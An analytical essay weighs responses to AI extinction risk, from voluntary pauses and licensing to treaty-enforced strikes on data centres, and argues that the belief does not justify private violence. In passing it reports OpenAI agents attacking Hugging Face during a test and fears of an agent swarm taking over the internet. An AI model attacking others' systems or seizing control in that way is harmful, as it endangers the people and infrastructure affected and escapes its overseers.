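Someone who accepts a 10% chance of extinction still has to choose between very different responses. A company might wait a few weeks before training its next model, or governments might bomb a data centre that breaks a treaty. Critics say the belief leads on from there to private attacks. Five tests help to tell these measures apart:

- Effectiveness: would the measure lower the chance of extinction?
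- Necessity: would something milder work as well?
- Proportionality: is the reduction worth the harm the measure does?
- Reversibility: can people undo it if it proves to be a mistake?
- Legitimate authority: does whoever imposes it have the right to decide for the people it affects?

| Measure | Who decides | How easily people can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | The company | At once |
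| Licensing and audits | A legislature and its regulator | A regulator can approve a blocked model later |
| Binding moratorium | A legislature, or many governments together | A new law can end it, but lost years don't come back |
| Treaty enforced by force | The governments that sign it | A country can rebuild a data centre, but nobody can undo a war |
| Private violence | Whoever feels sure enough | Not at all, if somebody dies |

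### Voluntary pauses

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and this recursive self-improvement could outrun anyone's ability to understand the systems. Second, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

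Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. He links his plan to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and insists that pacing does not mean halting.

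Anthropic has since acted on this in a small way. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and improve its alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also try waiting 14 days before using that model in research on better ones. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), dozens of technical staff have moved to safety work and more than 100 others will join them.

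Delays like this do hardly any harm, and nobody disputes a company's right to train its own model later. Even if the whole industry waited six weeks, about 700,000 lives would be lost according to the invented figures for a year's delay, so the wait would only have to lower the risk by about a hundredth of a percentage point to be justified. But one company's pause may not lower the risk at all. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if the others carry on, one of them could build a dangerous system almost as soon.

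Sam Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's September essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added a large qualification, saying that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about either of Amodei's worries, because companies use AI internally to build better AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test rather than while serving customers.

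Companies could agree to hold back their products, but competition law may forbid such agreements between rivals. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advised AI labs on this risk in November, in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support. According to InfoCom, he also says that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

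Some researchers think even a voluntary slowdown is unnecessary. When Anthropic said in June that it would explore whether a coordinated slowdown could work, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't see the cause for concern (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The later Hugging Face attack makes his view harder to defend, though it doesn't show that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

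### Licensing and audits

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require what he had asked companies to do voluntarily. Companies would have to assess the risks of training, internal use and release. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

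A 1% risk of extinction would easily justify these rules. Regulators already keep aircraft and medicines off the market until somebody has tested them, though far fewer lives are at stake. The serious doubts are about whether the rules would work.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* collects several objections to the CEO's plan. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, says the waiting periods are too short and nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the plan's aims but can't see how to write a reporting rule that a reluctant company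 couldn't game. He adds that the evaluators companies have let in so far don't have all the access they were promised.

A licensing law must specify whether a company may go ahead when the tests are inconclusive. The licence means little if it may, and amounts to a moratorium until somebody invents a reliable test if it may not.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy institute, says that Anthropic's lobbyists have backed only one federal bill. By his account, it would have overridden some state laws and kept the government from blocking dangerous models unless catastrophe was imminent. That is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic will fight for Amodei's plan, but it doesn't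 make the plan bad, and legislators can adopt the rules without letting Anthropic write them.

Legislatures may take a long time to deliberate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He argues for voluntary standards in the meantime because institutions are so slow. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to work on these standards together.

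### A binding moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced AI development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules. Sanders compares the situation to racing towards a cliff, where the driver should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator.

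Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that only the first is an objection to acting alone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

Yudkowsky also thinks that a ban in one country would fail. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that if data centres were legal only in Iceland, an Icelandic superintelligence could still kill everyone. Stopping a coal-fired power station, by contrast, achieves something even if other countries keep building them.

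A worldwide moratorium looks unlikely at present. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal for a much milder slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of a moratorium.

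People also disagree about what a moratorium would achieve. Readers debated this under extracts from Yudkowsky's 2023 Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, in which he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more. One reader argued that a pause only delays AI's benefits if AI is easy to control, and only delays extinction if control is impossible. A pause would help only in the cases between, which he thought might not exist. Another replied that nobody knows how hard control is, and that if it is impossible, humanity can survive by never building superhuman AI.

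The first reader also estimated that 1.9 to 3.8 billion people would die from ageing during a 30-year ban. Even the lower figure is roughly the number of people who would die from all causes in 30 years at today's rate. If AI would have prevented 1.9 billion deaths, a ban would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 24 percentage points to save more lives than AI would have, counting only people alive now. That is possible if the risk is at least 95%, as Yudkowsky estimates, but not if it is 10 to 20%, Hinton's public estimate, even if the ban removed the whole risk. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of those deaths, a reduction of 2.4 points would be enough, so Hinton's estimate could justify the ban too.

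A moratorium has one clear advantage over continued development, which is that governments can lift it, whereas nobody could recall a hostile superintelligence. But a ban can remain in place after the reasons for it have gone. One of the same readers fears that restrictions on AI would become dogma, as he thinks happened with civil nuclear power. Regular votes on whether to renew the moratorium would reduce this danger.

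### A treaty that states enforce

In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted a cap on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In his 2026 version, an international body would supervise the few data centres that hold all the specialised chips. His 2025 book with Soares argues for the same kind of treaty, though Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven.

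Marc Andreessen was among those who took Yudkowsky's 2023 article as a call for violence. Liron Shapira, a member of PauseAI who hosts a debate show, responds by asking what the signatories should do when somebody breaks the treaty. Any law against a dangerous activity is ultimately backed by force. Some opponents also misquote the proposal. Yudkowsky never suggested using nuclear weapons on a data centre, and he says a conventional missile would be enough.

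Still, readers could find the article alarming without misquoting him. Besides the sentence about an airstrike, he wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

Suppose a strike on a data centre had a 2% chance of starting a war that killed 2 billion people. The expected death toll would be 40 million, so the strike would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. It could do so if the data centre was close to producing a superintelligence, or if sparing it would make the treaty collapse. On these figures, a site that had committed only a technical violation wouldn't be worth bombing.

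Yudkowsky replies that a clear threat makes war less likely. He mentions one account of 1939 in which Hitler mistook Britain's polite warnings about Poland for weakness. If North Korea built a secret data centre with stolen chips, he would have diplomats explain that the great powers were terrified and would destroy it. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, because that would end badly for North Korea. This is ordinary deterrence, which has worked for decades but could still fail. The plan also depends on the great powers agreeing with one another.

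Their agreement also matters for legitimacy. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A state that never signed the treaty could fairly call an unapproved strike an act of war, however frightened the attackers were. The Council's approval would make the strike lawful, but any of the five permanent members could veto that approval.

The other common objection is that such a treaty would require tyranny. Abrams mentions the 2025 San Francisco lectures in which Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, put this in religious terms and warned of a "luddite antichrist". Thiel argues that frightened people would hand power to a world government that promised them safety and put a stop to science, and a secular reader can share that worry.

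Yudkowsky replies with the example of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from acquiring them. Instead, rival governments built a system of inspections and agreements that most people never notice. He argues that a rule against building a superintelligence in an illegal data centre would likewise add little to what ordinary people are forbidden to do.

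This answer is good but incomplete. One reader of Astral Codex Ten adds that a warhead is in some ways easier to hide than a working cluster of AI chips, which needs a lot of power. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and humanity has survived that. Yudkowsky thinks it would not survive even one superintelligence, so an AI treaty would have to succeed much more completely than the nuclear one has.

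A treaty limiting computing power might become more intrusive with time. Yudkowsky expects the ceiling to fall as training methods improve. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year, it will need about 98 after ten years. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary server rooms as well as giant data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares's book already suggests a limit of around eight of the best chips of 2024. Thiel's fear is exaggerated if the treaty only has to last a decade, but it is harder to dismiss if the treaty has to be permanent.

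### Does the belief require private violence?

After the attack on Altman's house, critics claimed that doomers are committed to something much worse than treaties. The Dossier asked what moral framework permits people who expect extinction "to only write strongly worded op-eds", and what they will do if democracy proves too slow. Written out in full, the argument needs these premises:

1. Advanced AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
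2. To prevent a disaster on that scale, a person may do almost anything, including kill.
3. Lawful methods won't stop it in time.
4. Violence against the people or companies involved would stop it, or at least improve the odds.
5. So anyone who accepts the first premise ought to support such violence.

Critics seldom state the fourth premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Yudkowsky says some critics also call the belief false because it would justify violence, but a dangerous belief can still be true.

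In his own reply, he disputes the fourth premise. If Demis Hassabis decided to shut down Google DeepMind, which he runs, the company would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its share of the chips. No single researcher is essential either, because somebody else would make the same discovery a few months later. He argues that closing 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares this to a parent whose child has cancer, who can't cure it by killing puppies, however desperate the parent is.

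A commenter objected that the comparison is unfair because nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, whereas the attacker believes that Altman is helping to cause the disaster. Another suggested that the attacker might hope to scare executives into changing course. An attack might scare a few people out of the industry, but it would also bring the companies public sympathy and police protection, and reduce support for their opponents, as the experiments on violent protest suggest. Suppose an attack has one chance in 1,000 of lowering the risk of extinction by a percentage point, and one chance in 100 of preventing a law that would have lowered it by the same amount. In expectation, the attack would then lead to about 720,000 more deaths than it prevents, not counting anyone it kills directly.

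Yudkowsky also claims that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in places with functioning police. Some readers disputed this by pointing to the American Revolution, and one argued that violent movements that win tend to hide their violence. Another, who had reviewed the research, was 80% confident that violent protests don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire. "Violence never works" is therefore too strong. Yudkowsky needs only the narrower claim that scattered attacks can't stop a worldwide industry, which is much easier to defend.

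The third premise is no better. If lawful campaigners can't persuade the American and Chinese governments to restrain AI, a handful of attackers certainly can't defeat them. Lawful campaigning hasn't failed, either. By the end of 2026, there was a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence, and the head of a leading AI company was asking for the power to block dangerous models.

The second premise assumes a morality that most people reject. Many think it wrong to kill an innocent person even to save several others, and a doomer can think so too. Some philosophers, however, hold that such rules give way when the stakes are high enough, and no stakes are higher than extinction. But even they would require that the killing avert the disaster and that nothing else would, and a firebomb meets neither condition.

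There is also reason to distrust anyone who thinks he has found the exceptional case in which an attack would help. If believers may act on their own judgment, the people with the worst judgment will decide whether attacks happen. About 45 million Americans think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and if one in a million of them wrongly concludes that an attack would help, there will be about 45 attacks. Confident people have misjudged lesser questions, too. Environmentalists who fought nuclear power meant to protect the planet but probably made global warming worse.

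### Why state enforcement is different

Yudkowsky argues that this distrust should not extend to his treaty, even though missiles kill people just as firebombs do. Good laws, he says, make force predictable and avoidable, and limit who may use it. A person who pays her taxes knows that nobody will shoot her over them. A company that obeyed an AI treaty would be equally safe, but Altman could not have protected himself from a firebomb by obeying any published rule.

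One commenter accepts that predictable punishment is better than vigilante justice, but denies that only states can provide it. The commenter points out that in the English Civil War, Parliament fought a king who was breaking the country's own rules, and that some governments today use force capriciously. These examples show that force isn't legitimate merely because a state uses it. But they don't help justify a lone attacker who acts only on his own opinion, without the institution, precedents and public support that Parliament had.

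The difference means that someone can consistently support the treaty and condemn the firebomb, just as most people support prisons and condemn kidnapping. A strike under a treaty can still be wrong, though, because a lawful strike can be disproportionate.

### Is the refusal merely tactical?

In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the technology investor Garry Tan says of Yudkowsky, "His restraint is strategic, not moral." Tan describes how a journalist asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't attacking data centres himself. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether the journalist, on reading that he had done so, would conclude that AI had been stopped. Tan notes that Yudkowsky did not say violence was wrong.

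The argument that doomers are committed to violence needs the premise that violence would help, and a doomer who denies this has answered the argument, whatever else he believes. People who give a practical reason for refraining from a crime often have a moral one as well. Yudkowsky says he relies on the practical reason because some listeners would not believe that doomers are good people with morals, but anyone can see that an attack wouldn't work. He also wrote that Altman should have no fear of "fire in the night".

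Tan's complaint is stronger as a criticism of how doomers persuade. A purely practical reason against violence holds only while the facts support it. Suppose a treaty had closed every large data centre except one, and a private saboteur could destroy it. Yudkowsky could no longer argue that others would carry on. To tell the saboteur to leave the matter to governments, he would need the argument about lawful authority or a plain rule against killing. A disturbed young man may also wrongly believe that he has found such a case. A doomer who speaks to people like him should therefore say both that violence won't work, which may persuade someone who has given up on morality, and that it is wrong, which may persuade someone who is sure that his plan is the exception.

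Yudkowsky adds that some people who want faster AI have taunted doomers for being peaceful. He reasons that they would fear violence if they expected it to hurt their side, so the taunts show that it helps them. To his credit, he calls the taunters "bad apples and not a bad barrel", applying to his opponents the same rule he asks them to apply to doomers.

### Who is answerable for how people describe the risk

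Abrams, who thinks apocalyptic language makes violence more likely, notes that the Islamic State used a vision of the end of days to set aside ordinary morality. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, pointed to the disaster he expected from technology to justify nearly 20 years of bombings. Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but base what they say on facts instead of fear.

This advice is hard for someone like Yudkowsky to follow, because if his estimate is sincere, he can't report it without frightening people. He would be lying if he gave a lower number, and an engineer who expects a bridge to collapse ought to say so even if one driver might panic. Yudkowsky argues that leaders must tell their followers to behave, but can't be expected to succeed every time, because some people are mentally ill. If every subject that might provoke one of them were off limits, nobody could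 warn of any serious danger.

He is right about the number, but speakers are also responsible for their wording. Tan quotes Stop AI as saying that it was trying to slow OpenAI down "in their attempted murder of everyone". Nearly everybody accepts that a bystander may use force against a murderer in the act, so this phrase adds a moral premise that the estimate alone does not contain. A speaker who thinks that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives can call them reckless without being any less accurate.

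Organisations are also responsible for how they respond to warning signs. Tan alleges that a member of PauseAI's forum once flagged violent rhetoric there, and that the moderators deleted the warning and did nothing about the rhetoric. If that is true, it is a worse failing than publishing a high estimate of the risk, because the moderators had been warned of a specific danger and could have acted.

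The AI industry bears some responsibility too. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people feel desperate. This fits the CSIS researchers' concern about people who come to believe that protests and elections can't stop AI. An executive who tells the public that AI will take their jobs however they vote encourages that belief, even if he never mentions extinction.

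Yudkowsky's best argument against violence has a similar danger. He tells people that stopping one company, one executive or one city's data centres would not change the outcome. A frightened listener who remembers only this may conclude that nothing can be done. Anyone who uses the argument should at the same time explain what people can still do lawfully, starting with the bills already before their representatives.
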